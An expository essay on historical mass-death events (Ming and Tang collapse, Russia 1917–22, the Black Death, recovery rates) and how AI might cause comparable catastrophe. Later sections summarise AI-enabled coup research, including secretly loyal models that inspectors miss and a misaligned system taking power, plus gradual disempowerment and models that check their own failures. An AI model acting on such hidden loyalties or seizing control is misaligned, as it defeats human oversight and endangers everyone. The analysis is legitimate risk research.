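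The estimate of 25 million deaths, or 4.6% of humanity, covers 27 years. Even if half of those people died in the worst five years, that would be 2.3% of humanity. The number is uncertain, because even Deng, who usually defends China's official population counts, accepts that some of the figures from about 1650 to 1750 do not add up. The estimate also includes victims of drought, epidemics and the Manchu conquest, so nobody can tell how many would have lived if the Ming government had kept working.

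### A state that survived but lost its reach

The Tang dynasty lasted for about 150 years after An Lushan's rebellion began in 755, but it never recovered full control of China. Military governors in the north-east kept the taxes they collected and often passed their posts to their sons. The court relied increasingly on southern grain shipped up the Grand Canal and on revenue from a state salt monopoly. In 780 it replaced a tax system that depended on accurate registers of people with one based mainly on property and land.

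Many families who vanished from the court's registers were living under someone else's control. A governor who kept taxes owed to the court could still pay soldiers, punish bandits and open a granary. Having someone govern their province mattered more to ordinary people than whether the emperor's orders reached it. The dynasty's final decades were much more violent. A rebel army took the capital in 881, and the last Tang emperor lost his throne in 907.

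### Russia, 1917–22

Russia's collapse was much faster. In March 1917 people in Petrograd, the capital, protested about bread shortages. Soldiers ordered to suppress the protests joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. The new Provisional Government stayed in the First World War, but soldiers deserted and peasants seized land. The Bolsheviks overthrew the government in November, and a civil war followed.

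Food then stopped moving from farms to cities. The railways were breaking down, and peasants had few reasons to sell grain because money was losing its value and factories made little that they wanted to buy. The Bolsheviks sent armed men to take the grain, and peasants responded by planting less. City people left to look for food, and Petrograd lost about two-thirds of its population between 1917 and 1920. Typhus, which lice carry, spread through crowded trains and barracks and killed perhaps 2 to 3 million people across the country.

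When drought came in 1920 and 1921, villages on the Volga had almost no reserves left. Around 5 million people died in the famine. It eased after the government replaced the seizures with a fixed tax, foreign relief arrived and the 1922 harvest was better. At its peak, the American Relief Administration fed about 10 million people a day.

Common estimates of excess deaths from the civil war, epidemics and famine run from about 7 million to 12 million, or 0.4–0.6% of humanity. Many of these people died because rival governments took their grain but were too weak to feed or protect them. Outsiders could help because other states still worked, but that help might not have come if many states had collapsed at once.

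### How often crises end in collapse

Famous collapses are a biased sample, because historians write most about the worst cases. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder et al., 2025) tried to correct for this by coding 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age in the same way, recording outcomes such as civil war, epidemics, population decline and constitutional reform. The outcomes were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable, and the paper concluded that there is no typical crisis.

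In a 2024 preprint of the study, the median crisis lasted 22 years. About half involved civil war, but only around 5% ended in some kind of collapse. The 5% figure may be too low, because the team left out about 80 cases with too little data, and a state that collapses tends to leave fewer records. Turchin had earlier told Salon (2023) that roughly four in five of a set of about 100 crises led to state breakdown. "Breakdown" includes revolutions and civil wars after which a new government takes over, so it is much more common than collapse.

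Age may make states more vulnerable. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) analyses how long states last, using statistical methods that researchers apply to human lifespans. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the data covered 324 pre-modern states over five millennia. The risk that a state would end rose during its first 200 years and then levelled off. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, argues that droughts and other shocks are often only triggers whose effect depends on conditions inside the society.

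These results don't show how often states collapse, because states also end through conquest and coups. In a computer model of Old World states, *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* found that 30% ended in internal collapse and neighbours annexed the rest. All of the largest empires in the model collapsed from within, since few rivals were big enough to invade them. *Cliophysics*, a study of African polities, found that in some countries the risk of failure was high when the state was new, then levelled off, and later rose again.

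Scheffer says modern societies are not immune to the forces that destabilised earlier ones, according to the University of Exeter. But modern governments have better communications, medicine and access to foreign aid. None of these studies measured how many people a collapse killed.

### Whether ordinary people were better off

Luke Kemp, who co-wrote the study of ageing states, argues in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that some collapses left ordinary people better off. Many early states served a small elite that took grain, labour and soldiers from everyone else. When such a state fell, farmers could stop paying its taxes. Kemp points to skeletons suggesting that people became taller and healthier after the western Roman Empire fell.

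Skeletons can show how well the survivors and their children ate, but they are weak evidence of how many people died. If a third of a population dies, the rest have more land each and may grow taller, so better health after a collapse doesn't rule out a high death toll during it. Monte Albán is stronger support for Kemp, because the population there also rose.

Kemp does not think a modern collapse would be so mild. Most people in the past could grow their own food, while people today depend on long supply chains and specialised jobs. Some governments now also have nuclear weapons.

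### Whether collapse alone could kill a tenth

No state collapse on record has killed a tenth of humanity, alone or combined with other causes, partly because any one state holds only a fraction of the world's people. If the Ming empire had about 150 million people, more than a third of them would have had to die for its collapse to kill a tenth of humanity. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 3 million people died of violence, hunger and disease in France during the religious wars of the late sixteenth century. Those deaths amounted to well under 1% of humanity.

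For state collapse to kill a tenth of humanity today, many governments would almost certainly still have to fail together, or one failure would have to set off a war or famine far beyond its borders. India, the most populous country, has nearly 1.5 billion people. If its government collapsed and no other country suffered, more than half of all Indians would have to die within five years to reach that toll.

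### Unrest after rapid job loss

AI could contribute to a collapse by putting many people out of work quickly. This argument fits structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone developed and Turchin extended. *Crises Averted*, by Hoyer and colleagues, describes the pressures that the theory associates with crises: living standards fall for most people, too many ambitious people compete for elite positions, and the state runs short of money. A riot, an assassination or a famine can then set off a revolt.

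For AI to cause a state to collapse, it would first have to remove jobs faster than people could find new ones. Those who lost out would have to blame the government or the elite, and be able to organise. This is plausible if many of them are graduates, who often have the skills and contacts to lead a movement. The government would also have to lose tax revenue from wages without replacing it with taxes on profits. Finally, it would have to respond so badly that it lost control of its territory.

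The weakest link is between pressure and collapse. Hoyer and colleagues argue that similar pressures lead to very different outcomes. They examine four cases in which reform, sometimes combined with repression, kept a crisis from becoming much worse: early Republican Rome, England in the early to mid nineteenth century, Russia under Alexander II, and the United States in the Progressive Era.

These cases were chosen because they ended comparatively well, so they are evidence that governments can avoid disaster but not that they usually do. Reform may also only delay disaster. In Russia, Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861, and the state collapsed 56 years later. If AI displaced workers within a few years, governments would have less time to adapt than many earlier reformers had.

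Even a successful revolution would cause mass death only if the unrest stopped food, clean water or medical care from reaching very large numbers of people, as the breakdown of transport and trade did in Russia. This would also have to happen in many countries at about the same time. Rapid job loss could affect many countries at once, but their governments would differ in how much money they had and how they responded.

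### Seizing power without accomplices

A would-be dictator has always needed other people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and workers have to turn up. In Petrograd in 1917, the tsar lost power when his troops stopped obeying. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in a 2025 report that AI could remove this obstacle. Davidson discusses it in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview. Their argument depends on four premises:

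1. AI systems become able to do most of the work for which a coup now needs people, including planning, hacking, administration and eventually fighting.
2. A few people, such as the heads of an AI company or a government, control the most capable systems.
3. Those systems obey them even when the orders are illegal. Their developers may have made them openly loyal to one leader, or given them a secret loyalty that inspectors miss.
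4. Nobody with comparable power stops the plotters in time.

A strong objection is that a group planning a coup with brilliant software would still have to defeat an army, and armed forces have good reasons not to hand their weapons to systems that one person could command. If several companies and countries have similar AI, the plotters' opponents can use it too. But Davidson and his co-authors worry that AI could speed up AI research and quickly put one developer far ahead. They also expect military competition to push governments to automate their forces before they have made it safe. Whether a coup becomes feasible therefore depends on how fast one group pulls ahead and how carefully armed forces divide control of their systems.

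The plotters might also fail to keep the power they seized. In the online discussion *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter points out that they would have to trust AI systems to take power, and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. This added danger to the plotters does not make a coup any safer for everyone else.

A coup need not cause a collapse. The new rulers might tax, police and distribute food more effectively than the old ones. Mass death would require something more: the rulers could kill or starve people they no longer needed, the coup could split the armed forces and start a civil war, or another country could attack to stop the new rulers. Autonomous weapons would make the killing easier, but the rulers would probably need to control several large countries or become involved in a nuclear war to kill a tenth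 of humanity.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their institutions without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the premise that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People therefore do much of the work and, through their spending, decide much of what is produced.

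States depend on citizens to pay taxes, on soldiers and police to carry out orders they might refuse, and on officials to use their own judgement when they apply the law. Voting is the visible way people control the state, but Kulveit and colleagues think this everyday dependence may matter more.

Their next premise is that AI will replace people in most of these roles because it is cheaper and better. A company that keeps people in charge could lose to one that does not, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. As institutions need people less, people lose their influence over them. Efforts to fix one institution may weaken another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

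Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may still be rich and comfortable but have little say over the future, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or companies might stop maintaining supply chains that serve only people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses and then to people being unable to afford to survive. Much of the remedy it proposes comes at the end of that path, by making sure that people's needs are met.

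Rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than taxes, are the closest existing parallel. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that governments become less answerable to citizens whose taxes they do not need. But several oil-rich monarchies in the Persian Gulf give their citizens generous benefits while allowing them little political power, so they are much better evidence for relative disempowerment than for mass starvation. The parallel is also incomplete, because these rulers still rely on human soldiers, officials and workers.

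In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that people would fight back against the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He finds that both include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out strikes, protest movements, hostile voters and other reactions that could slow or reverse AI's spread. He draws on the historian Alex Roland's idea that people decide whether to use what a technology makes possible.

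Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and governments to use AI to detect and prevent unrest. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early years, when soldiers can still refuse orders and strikes still hurt employers. But he also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause sudden social upheaval, which might bring on unrest that weakens a state long before AI has replaced most people.

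Resistance also depends on people noticing that they are losing control. They may not notice, because the difference between an AI that completes tasks, such as driving a car, and one that governs society becomes less clear as people delegate more tasks. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Each request would be a task, and the politicians would still make the final decision, but they might have little basis for disagreeing with the AI.

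For gradual disempowerment to kill a tenth of humanity, people would have to lose access to food, water or shelter as well as influence, and be unable to produce enough for themselves. Governments or AI systems would have to let this happen even though a small part of a much richer economy could support everyone. The deaths would also have to come fast enough to meet the five-year test. A decline that permanently ended human control of the future might not meet it, because the decline could take several generations.

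## How causes combined, how fast people died and how populations recovered

Most of the deadliest events on record had several causes. Plague caused nearly all the deaths in the Black Death, but bad weather, hunger and a change in trade probably helped bring it to Europe. In Russia after 1917, violence, typhus and famine killed people during the same period, and governments were too weak to protect them.

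### From an eruption to the Black Death

In December 2025 the historian Martin Bauch and the geographer Ulf Büntgen proposed an explanation for why plague reached the Mediterranean in 1347, described in the University of Cambridge's *Volcanic eruptions set off a chain of events*. In their account, one or more eruptions around 1345 filled the upper air with ash and gas, and southern Europe had three unusually cold, wet summers in a row. Crops failed around the Mediterranean, so in 1347 Venice, Genoa and Pisa shipped in grain bought from the Mongols who ruled the northern shores of the Black Sea. The grain prevented mass starvation, but the ships most likely also carried infected fleas.

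That trade had only just reopened. According to the historian Hannah Barker, a trade war between the Italian cities and the Mongols had stopped the grain shipments, but both sides lost interest in the trade war as plague killed the Mongols and the Italians grew desperate for wheat (Wilke 2025, *Volcanoes may have helped spread the Black Death*).

Some of these links are much better supported than others:

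| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Eruption around 1345 | Sulphur in ice from Greenland and Antarctica; reports of strangely dark lunar eclipses | Sulphur measured; volcano unidentified |
| Cold summers, 1345–47 | "Blue rings" in Pyrenean trees, which form when cold keeps new wood from hardening | Cold measured; volcanic cause inferred |
| Failed harvests | Grain prices, administrative and legal records | Shortage documented; link to the eruption inferred |
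| Grain from the Black Sea, 1347 | Records of the Italian cities | Documented |
| Plague on the grain ships | First outbreaks match the ships' routes | Inferred |

Büntgen told Wilke that Mediterranean temperatures from 1345 to 1357 were slightly below average, but "nothing super striking". The explanation therefore depends on several bad summers coming together and on how the cities responded.

The pattern of outbreaks in Italy is the main evidence for the last link. According to Izdebski and colleagues, plague spread from the major grain ports in early 1348 but hardly spread in north-western Italy, which did not need grain from overseas. Bauch thinks Milan and Rome also escaped because they did not need to import grain. Venice sent some of its grain on to Padua and Trento. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) puts the death rate at 80% in Trento and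 45% in nearby Verona.

But busy grain ports also received people, rats and other goods, so an outbreak in one doesn't prove that the grain ships caused it. Scientific American's *How an Overlooked Eruption May Have Sparked the Black Death* also reports that the crop failure that caught Bauch's attention began in north-western Italy, which doesn't fit well with the claim that this region needed no foreign grain.

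The grain-trade account competes with the older one that Benedictow follows, in which Italians fleeing the siege of Kaffa took plague home. Scientific American reports that the older theory has been discredited in recent years. Bauch himself calls the grain trade only one of several possible explanations, according to DW's *Medieval plague caused by volcano eruption, researchers say* (2025).

Barker thinks the pandemic would not have happened if any one of these factors had been missing. That is hard to show, because plague had other ways into Europe. Jedwab and colleagues suggest it could have travelled up the Danube to Vienna, or along Russian rivers and across the Baltic. According to Science News' *A volcanic eruption might have helped bring the Black Plague to Europe*, Bauch and Büntgen accept that plague might have arrived by ship sooner or later, but argue that the grain shipments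 explain why it struck so many cities at almost the same time. This narrower claim is easier to defend, since plague was already present around the Black Sea and merchants had good reasons to reopen the trade.

### When one cause makes another worse

Hunger and overwork can raise a disease's death toll directly, whereas the eruption did not make plague any deadlier. Mexico's epidemic of 1545–48 killed 5 to 15 million people. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) used tree rings to show that the epidemic struck during Mexico's worst drought in 600 years. Spanish colonists also forced native people to work in mines and fields, and fed them poorly.

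Acuna-Soto and colleagues propose that the disease was a local haemorrhagic fever spread by rodents. Drought would have crowded the rodents around the remaining food and water, where they could infect one another, and rain would then have let them multiply and spread into fields and homes. Consistent with this, the epidemic began during a brief wet spell. It also largely spared the coasts, which would be odd for a disease from Europe. But geneticists have since found *Salmonella* bacteria in the teeth of people who died in southern Mexico at the time, so the epidemic may have been a different disease. The drought and forced labour would have weakened people whichever disease it was.

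Hunger can make an epidemic much deadlier by spreading the disease to more people and making them more likely to die from it. A hypothetical disease that infects half of a population and kills a tenth of those infected would kill 5% of everyone. If hunger drove people into crowded camps, so that three-quarters caught the disease, and also doubled their risk of dying from it, the toll would be 15%. The crowding alone would raise the toll to 7.5%, and the doubled risk alone to 10%.

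Cool weather also reduced crop yields in England during the Black Death and again during the second wave of plague in 1361, according to *Selective mortality during famine and plague events in medieval London*. The number of deaths that hunger added is unknown.

Protections can also keep causes from combining. Earlier public health campaigns limited epidemics during China's famine of 1959–61, and imported grain kept people in Italy from starving. But the trade that protected Italian cities from famine also exposed them to plague. An AI system could contribute to mass death by weakening a protection against some other danger, even if it didn't create that danger.

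### How fast people died

To kill a tenth of a population within five years, an event has to kill an average of 2% a year. The rates in the table are each event's total death toll divided by its length. The rates for Russia and China assume populations of about 150 million and 660 million.

| Event and people affected | Duration | Average killed per year | Worst known period | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
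| Mongol invasion of Hungary | 1 year | 10–50%, very uncertain | The same year | Ten months west of the Danube, very little on the plain |
| Black Death, England | 3 years | 15% | 1349 | A year after plague reached Constantinople |
| Epidemic in Mexico, 1545–48 | 3 years | Up to 27% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Americas, 1492–1600 | 108 years | 0.8% of the original population | 1520, when smallpox killed 30–50% of Mexicans | Often none, because disease arrived before Europeans |
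| 1918 influenza, world | 2 years | 0.5–2.7% | Autumn 1918 | A few months between the mild wave and the deadly one |
| Russia, 1917–22 | 5 years | 0.9–1.6% | Famine of 1921–22 | Months, as the harvest failed |
| Famine in China | 3 years | 0.8–2.8% | 1960 | Six months or more after Peng Dehuai's warning |
| Cambodia | 45 months | 5–7% | Unknown | Nearly four years |
| Rwanda | 100 days | 7–11% in total | The same 100 days | Days once the killing began |
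| COVID-19, world | 4 years | 0.08% | 2021 | Two months before it reached every inhabited continent |
| Full-scale nuclear war, modelled | 2 years | 40% | The second year | Minutes before the explosions, months while stored food lasts |

The figures for England and the Americas are falls in population, so they reflect fewer births as well as deaths. The average for the Americas looks low because the table gives losses as a share of the population in 1492. A fall of 90% in 108 years is just over 2% a year when measured against the people still alive each year.

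Several regional events killed far more than 2% a year, but they affected too few people to kill a tenth of humanity. The 1918 influenza reached most of the world and, on the highest estimate, killed more than 2% a year, but it faded after two years. Only the modelled nuclear war is worldwide and kills fast enough for long enough to reach a tenth. Among real events, the Black Death comes closest because it killed very quickly and kept spreading to new places for seven years.

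Having time to respond did not always help. English towns had about a year to prepare after plague reached Constantinople, but nobody knew how to stop it. Jedwab and colleagues date the first use of the word "quarantine" to 1377, in Ragusa, now Dubrovnik. China's leaders knew how to prevent a famine and had huge grain reserves, but they let about a year pass after Peng's warning.

### How long recovery took

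Demographic recovery means the return of a population to its earlier size. If growth is steady, the time it takes is:

**years to recover = ln(size before ÷ size after) ÷ annual growth rate**

At 1% growth a year, a population that loses 3% of its people recovers in about three years. One that loses 46%, as England did between 1348 and 1351, needs 62 years, and one that loses 90% needs 230.

| Population | Before | Lowest point | Back to its earlier size |
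|---|---|---|---|
| England | 4.8 million (1348) | 1.9 million (1450) | Early seventeenth century |
| Mexico | About 20 million (1519) | 1–1.5 million (seventeenth century) | Twentieth century |
| World, 1918 | 1.9 billion | 17.5–100 million deaths | Within about five years |
| China | 672 million (1959) | 659 million (1961) | 1962 |

England's population kept falling for a century after the Black Death. *English Medieval Population* (Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen, 2011) uses records of tenants on individual manors and the poll tax of 1377 to estimate that England had 2.6 million people in 1351, 2.5 million in 1377 and 1.9 million in 1450. By 1541 the population was still only 2.83 million.

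Their main explanation is that plague kept returning, with national outbreaks in 1361–62, 1369 and 1375. If the later outbreaks killed mostly children and young people, as some historians think, there were also fewer parents in the next generation. Between 1450 and 1541 the population grew by about 0.44% a year. At that rate, and without further plagues, England would have regained its 1348 population by about 1490, more than a century earlier than it did.

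The pattern was broadly similar elsewhere in Europe. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto put Europe's population at 73.5 million in 1310 and 51 million in 1450. Mayhew and Ball argue that coinage also affected how soon populations recovered. Countries that reduced the precious metal in their coins more than England did had rising prices and earlier population growth, while England's long recession may have discouraged people from marrying and having children.

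Cities recovered sooner than England as a whole. In *Pandemics and Cities* (2020), Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama found that European cities on average regained their pre-plague populations within two centuries. People moved back to places with good farmland and trade routes, even if the death rate there had been high. In Nottingham, migrants from nearby villages were already arriving in the 1350s. But when villagers move to a city, fewer people remain in the countryside, so the city's recovery can hide a continuing loss there.

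In the Americas, the indigenous population was still only about 5.6 million in 1650. Newson finds the first signs of growth in Ecuador in the 1590s, though officials may simply have become better at registering people. Numbers began to rise in Mexico in the 1620s and 1630s, but not until the second half of the eighteenth century in Peru. By the time Mexico's total population regained its old size, it included many people of European and African descent, and many of the peoples who lived there in 1519 had not recovered.

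The losses of 1918 were much smaller relative to the population, and the world's population was already growing. In the 1920s it grew by roughly 20 million people a year, enough to replace even 100 million deaths in five years. In India, one of the worst-hit countries, the population was slightly smaller in the 1921 census than in 1911, but it grew 11% by 1931.

China's population recovered even faster after 1961. Couples who had delayed having children during the famine had them once food returned, and the official birth rate rose from 18 per thousand people in 1961 to 43 in 1963. The age groups reduced by child deaths and missing births remained unusually small even after the total population had recovered.

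If a tenth of humanity died today and the population then grew at its present rate of about 0.8% a year, it would return to its earlier size in 13 years. If the same disaster struck near the population peak expected in the mid-2080s, the population might never return to its earlier size, because it would have soon begun to shrink even without the disaster. In that case, the lack of a recovery in numbers would be poor evidence that the survivors were struggling.

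### Why some populations recovered faster

These cases differ most clearly in whether the cause came back. The 1918 virus became a seasonal illness, and China's government abandoned the policies that had caused the famine. But plague returned to England within 13 years, and in the Americas, people who survived smallpox could die a few years later of measles or typhus.

Jedwab and colleagues stress that the Black Death killed people but left land, buildings, tools and livestock untouched. Wages and income per person rose. If keeping these resources had been enough, the English should have had larger families and their population should have recovered quickly. It recovered slowly, so the return of plague seems to have mattered more than the resources survivors kept.

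Many indigenous Americans also lost their resources as colonists demanded their land and labour, which Newson thinks undermined whole communities. Epidemics also killed many adults. Widows and widowers in small communities had trouble finding new partners, and custom sometimes restricted whom they could marry, so they went years without having children. Livi-Bacci notes in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* (2006) that observers at the time blamed forced labour, war and upheaval as well as disease.

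Evidence from one valley in Peru suggests that the disease, war and famine of the Spanish invasion would not alone have caused such a long decline. SMU's *440-year-old document sheds new light on native population decline* describes how Alan Covey and two colleagues analysed a parish priest's detailed survey from 1569. The people of the Yucay Valley had recovered remarkably well from the invasion in the short term, but repeated disasters and rigid colonial rule reduced their numbers over the following generations.

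Outsiders can also help, as they did with food relief in Russia in the early 1920s and grain sales to China in 1961. A disaster that badly affected every country would leave few outsiders able to help.

These cases cannot show exactly how much each influence mattered, because they differ in many ways. By 1961, China had lost a far smaller share of its people than England had by 1351, and modern medicine let many more Chinese children survive.

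### Whether repeated disasters build resilience

There are many more cases in the archaeological record. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compared radiocarbon dates from 16 regions over 30,000 years. Larger populations leave more remains to date, so the number of dates from a period roughly indicates how many people lived then. The team fitted a growth curve to each region's dates and identified 154 downturns, when the number of dates fell well below the curve.

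For each downturn, they compared the level at the start (*b*), at the lowest point (*x*) and at the end (*e*):

**resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| ÷ (|b| + |b − x|)**

**resilience = 2|b − x| ÷ (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1**

A resistance of 1 means that the population did not fall, and a resilience of 1 means that it recovered completely. If a population fell from 100 to 60 and recovered to 90 by the end of the downturn, its resistance would be 0.43 and its resilience 0.6.

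The median resilience was 0.64, and in about 40% of downturns the population recovered to at least 90% of its starting level. Regions with more frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered more fully. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than other groups. Riris and colleagues suggest that survivors learned which practices worked and passed them on, but they did not test this.

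Part of the result may come from how the study measured frequency. For each downturn, it divided the number of downturns the region had experienced so far by the length of the current downturn. Short downturns therefore count as frequent almost by definition, and they are probably shallower too. Radiocarbon dates also measure human activity only roughly, and the median downturn lasted 98 years, so the study is weak evidence about a disaster that kills within five years.

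It also seems to conflict with the history of plague, where repeated outbreaks prevented recovery. Both could be true if the effect of repeated disasters depends on the time between them. A community hit once a century has time to regrow and to learn, whereas England had three national outbreaks in the 27 years after the Black Death. People also couldn't learn an effective response until one existed, and quarantine took decades to appear.

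### After a much larger loss

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considers disasters worse than the loss of a tenth of humanity, in which 50%, 90% or 99.99% of people die. She concludes that each would be unlikely to lead directly to extinction, even if government, power, industrial farming and water systems failed everywhere.

She argues that survivors would have a "grace period" in which to learn to farm, fish or hunt, because the dead would leave behind fuel, medicines, tools, books, and food in shops and warehouses. These supplies would last less than about a year if billions of people survived, but might last a decade if far fewer did. Between 1 and 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers, and she expects at least a tenth of them to keep the land and supplies they need.

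She also argues that scattered groups would be unlikely to all fail. If 8 million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out is:

**0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000**

The calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others'. Rodriguez acknowledges that the risk of extinction is higher if it is not independent. A nuclear winter or a persistent epidemic could threaten most groups at once, though she expects some regions to fare much better than others.

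The main objection is that modern people depend on complex supply chains. An undamaged fertiliser plant may be useless if its operators are dead or a foreign supplier has stopped delivering parts. One expert told Rodriguez that some specialists think the world economy would collapse if 40% of people died or stopped working, but she found no written source for the claim. She thinks 4 billion survivors would keep essential systems running in at least some places.

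Another weakness is that survivors may lack practical knowledge. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit knew how to live. Rodriguez replies that survivors would have access to written instructions, and she found that a popular survival guide covered most of the techniques that other lost explorers had lacked. But reading about a skill is much easier than relying on it in a bad winter. She also says she spent only five to ten hours on this part of the essay, using popular books, newspaper articles and interviews.

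People could also survive without managing to rebuild. Rodriguez left the risk of permanent technological stagnation for separate work. Europeans after 1350 kept farming with the same tools and methods, so their recovery cannot show whether survivors could restart an industrial economy.

In the mildest disaster she considers, half of humanity dies. If essential systems then failed everywhere, she expects the number of survivors to fall from 4 billion to between 10 and 100 million, a loss of more than 97%, mostly through hunger and violence over the remaining supplies. If a tenth of humanity died instead, about 7.5 billion people would be alive to prevent such a collapse, and the number of further deaths would depend largely on whether they could keep food, water and power flowing.

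## Which causes would have no precedent

Past disasters ended partly because their causes ran short of something they needed. Epidemics ran short of people to infect, and armies that lived off the land ran short of grain. An AI system might not have the same needs, so some of these limits might not apply to it.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt (2023) finds that the causes of the great losses of life he studied either started out very large, as a volcanic eruption does, or could grow, as microbes and organised groups of people do. He points out that people have invented many technologies and that none had directly caused one of these losses, so being new is not enough to make a technology dangerous on this scale. AI worries him because a model can be copied, much as microbes multiply, and its copies may be able to work together as an organised group does.

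A disaster caused by AI could differ from past disasters in four ways. It might adapt to people's response, continue as victims became scarce, come from a source that did not need living people, or involve many copies of one model failing together. Each of these has at least a partial precedent.

### A cause that adapts to the response

Microbes adapt to what people do, but without intent. A mutation that helps bacteria survive a drug appears by chance, and the bacteria that carry it multiply. Human enemies adapt on purpose. When Hungarian troops defended the crossings of the Danube in 1241–42, the Mongols crossed after the river froze.

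A capable AI system might plan as a general does and multiply as a microbe does, since anyone with the model and enough computers can run more copies. No past cause of mass death combined these two abilities. Enemy commanders are the nearest historical parallel and the best argument that such a cause has a precedent, but armies need food, pay and recruits, and a good general can be in only one place.

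In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, uses game theory to describe the danger. Standard game theory assumes that both players know every possible move, but a much more intelligent player could predict its opponent's strategy and use moves the opponent did not know about. Barak argues that defenders could still have the advantage in many settings if intelligence depends on computing power and they have more of it than attackers. His argument is convincing for criminals with a stolen model, but not for an AI system that attacks from the defenders' own computers.

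Physical work would also slow an AI system down. It could revise a plan in seconds, but it would have to wait for factories, deliveries and experiments, and people could use the delay to respond.

### A cause that does not fade as victims become scarce

Predators rarely wipe out their prey, because they starve when prey become hard to find. The standard model in ecology describes this with two equations, where *N* is the number of prey and *P* the number of predators:

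**change in prey = N × (r − aP)**

**change in predators = P × (eaN − m)**

Here *r* is how fast the prey would multiply if left alone, *a* is how readily a predator kills them, *e* is how well it turns kills into offspring, and *m* is the predators' death rate. When the number of prey falls below *m ÷ (ea)*, predators die faster than they breed, and the prey eventually recover. But if the predators have other food, which adds *g* to their growth, the second equation becomes:

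**change in predators = P × (eaN + g − m)**

If *g* is larger than *m*, the predators go on multiplying even when none of the original prey are left.

Steinhardt describes the same pattern among real species. Predators usually cause extinctions only when they have other food and reach prey that have not evolved defences against them. He cites Kilpatrick and Altizer, who found that a disease is more likely to wipe out a host species if it can infect other species or stays infectious for a long time.

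An AI system runs on electricity and chips, so it would not weaken merely because it had fewer people left to harm. The nearest parallel in human history is plague, which persisted in rodents whether or not people were dying of it. A nuclear winter would also continue however many people died, until the soot fell out of the sky. Mirror bacteria, if anyone made them, might survive without human hosts.

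A cause's ability to keep killing when few people are left matters much more for extinction than for the death of a tenth of humanity. Few causes would run short of victims while nine-tenths of people are still alive. Epidemics often slow down before a tenth have died, but usually because survivors have become immune or people are avoiding each other.

### A cause whose source does not need surviving humans

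Rulers who killed on a large scale nearly always needed some of their subjects alive. The Khmer Rouge depended on forced labour, and the Bolsheviks could seize grain only if peasants grew it. That dependence limited the killing much less than one might hope, because a government can kill many workers and still have enough left to serve it.

Colonists who wanted land more than labour may be the closest parallel to a killer that doesn't need its victims. In parts of the Americas and the Pacific, settlers gained from taking land even if its inhabitants died. But the settlers still needed other people to farm the land, transport goods and defend them. Volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts can kill without human help, but they aren't deliberate.

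AI systems currently depend completely on people, who make the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres, so an AI system that caused a worldwide collapse would probably soon stop working. This would change only if machines could do all of that work, including making and repairing more machines. Gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as institutions stop needing human workers, could end this dependence, and the protection it gives people, without any attack.

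An AI system could still cause a catastrophe before it reached that point. If a tenth of humanity died, plenty of people would remain to keep the power on. A system pursuing a badly chosen goal might also fail to consider its own survival.

### Correlated failure across copies of one model

Irish farmers in the 1840s grew potatoes from pieces of other potatoes, so huge numbers of plants were genetically identical. When a new blight arrived, it destroyed the crop across the country. Computers that run the same software can also fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world.

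Sharing a component can make a disaster far more likely without increasing the average number of failures. Suppose 100 countries each have a power grid with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, one grid fails in an average year, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about one in 13 million. If instead all 100 grids use the same AI model, and a fault in it has a 1% chance each year of shutting them all down, the average is still one failure a year, but the chance that ten or more fail in the same year rises to one in 100.

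An AI model's failure would be new because one model can do so many different jobs. Potatoes served only as food, so when they failed, a grain merchant could still report it. Copies of one AI model might run a power grid, forecast demand, advise the regulator and check one another's work. A flaw in the model could then affect the equipment as well as the people and systems meant to notice the problem.

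Sharing a model also has advantages. Many organisations cannot afford to keep their own software secure, and Barak suggests that protecting them may partly mean protecting and updating one common layer of AI. A company can correct every copy of a model far faster than farmers could replace a variety of potato, which helps if somebody spots the fault in time.

### How cheating spread among AI agents

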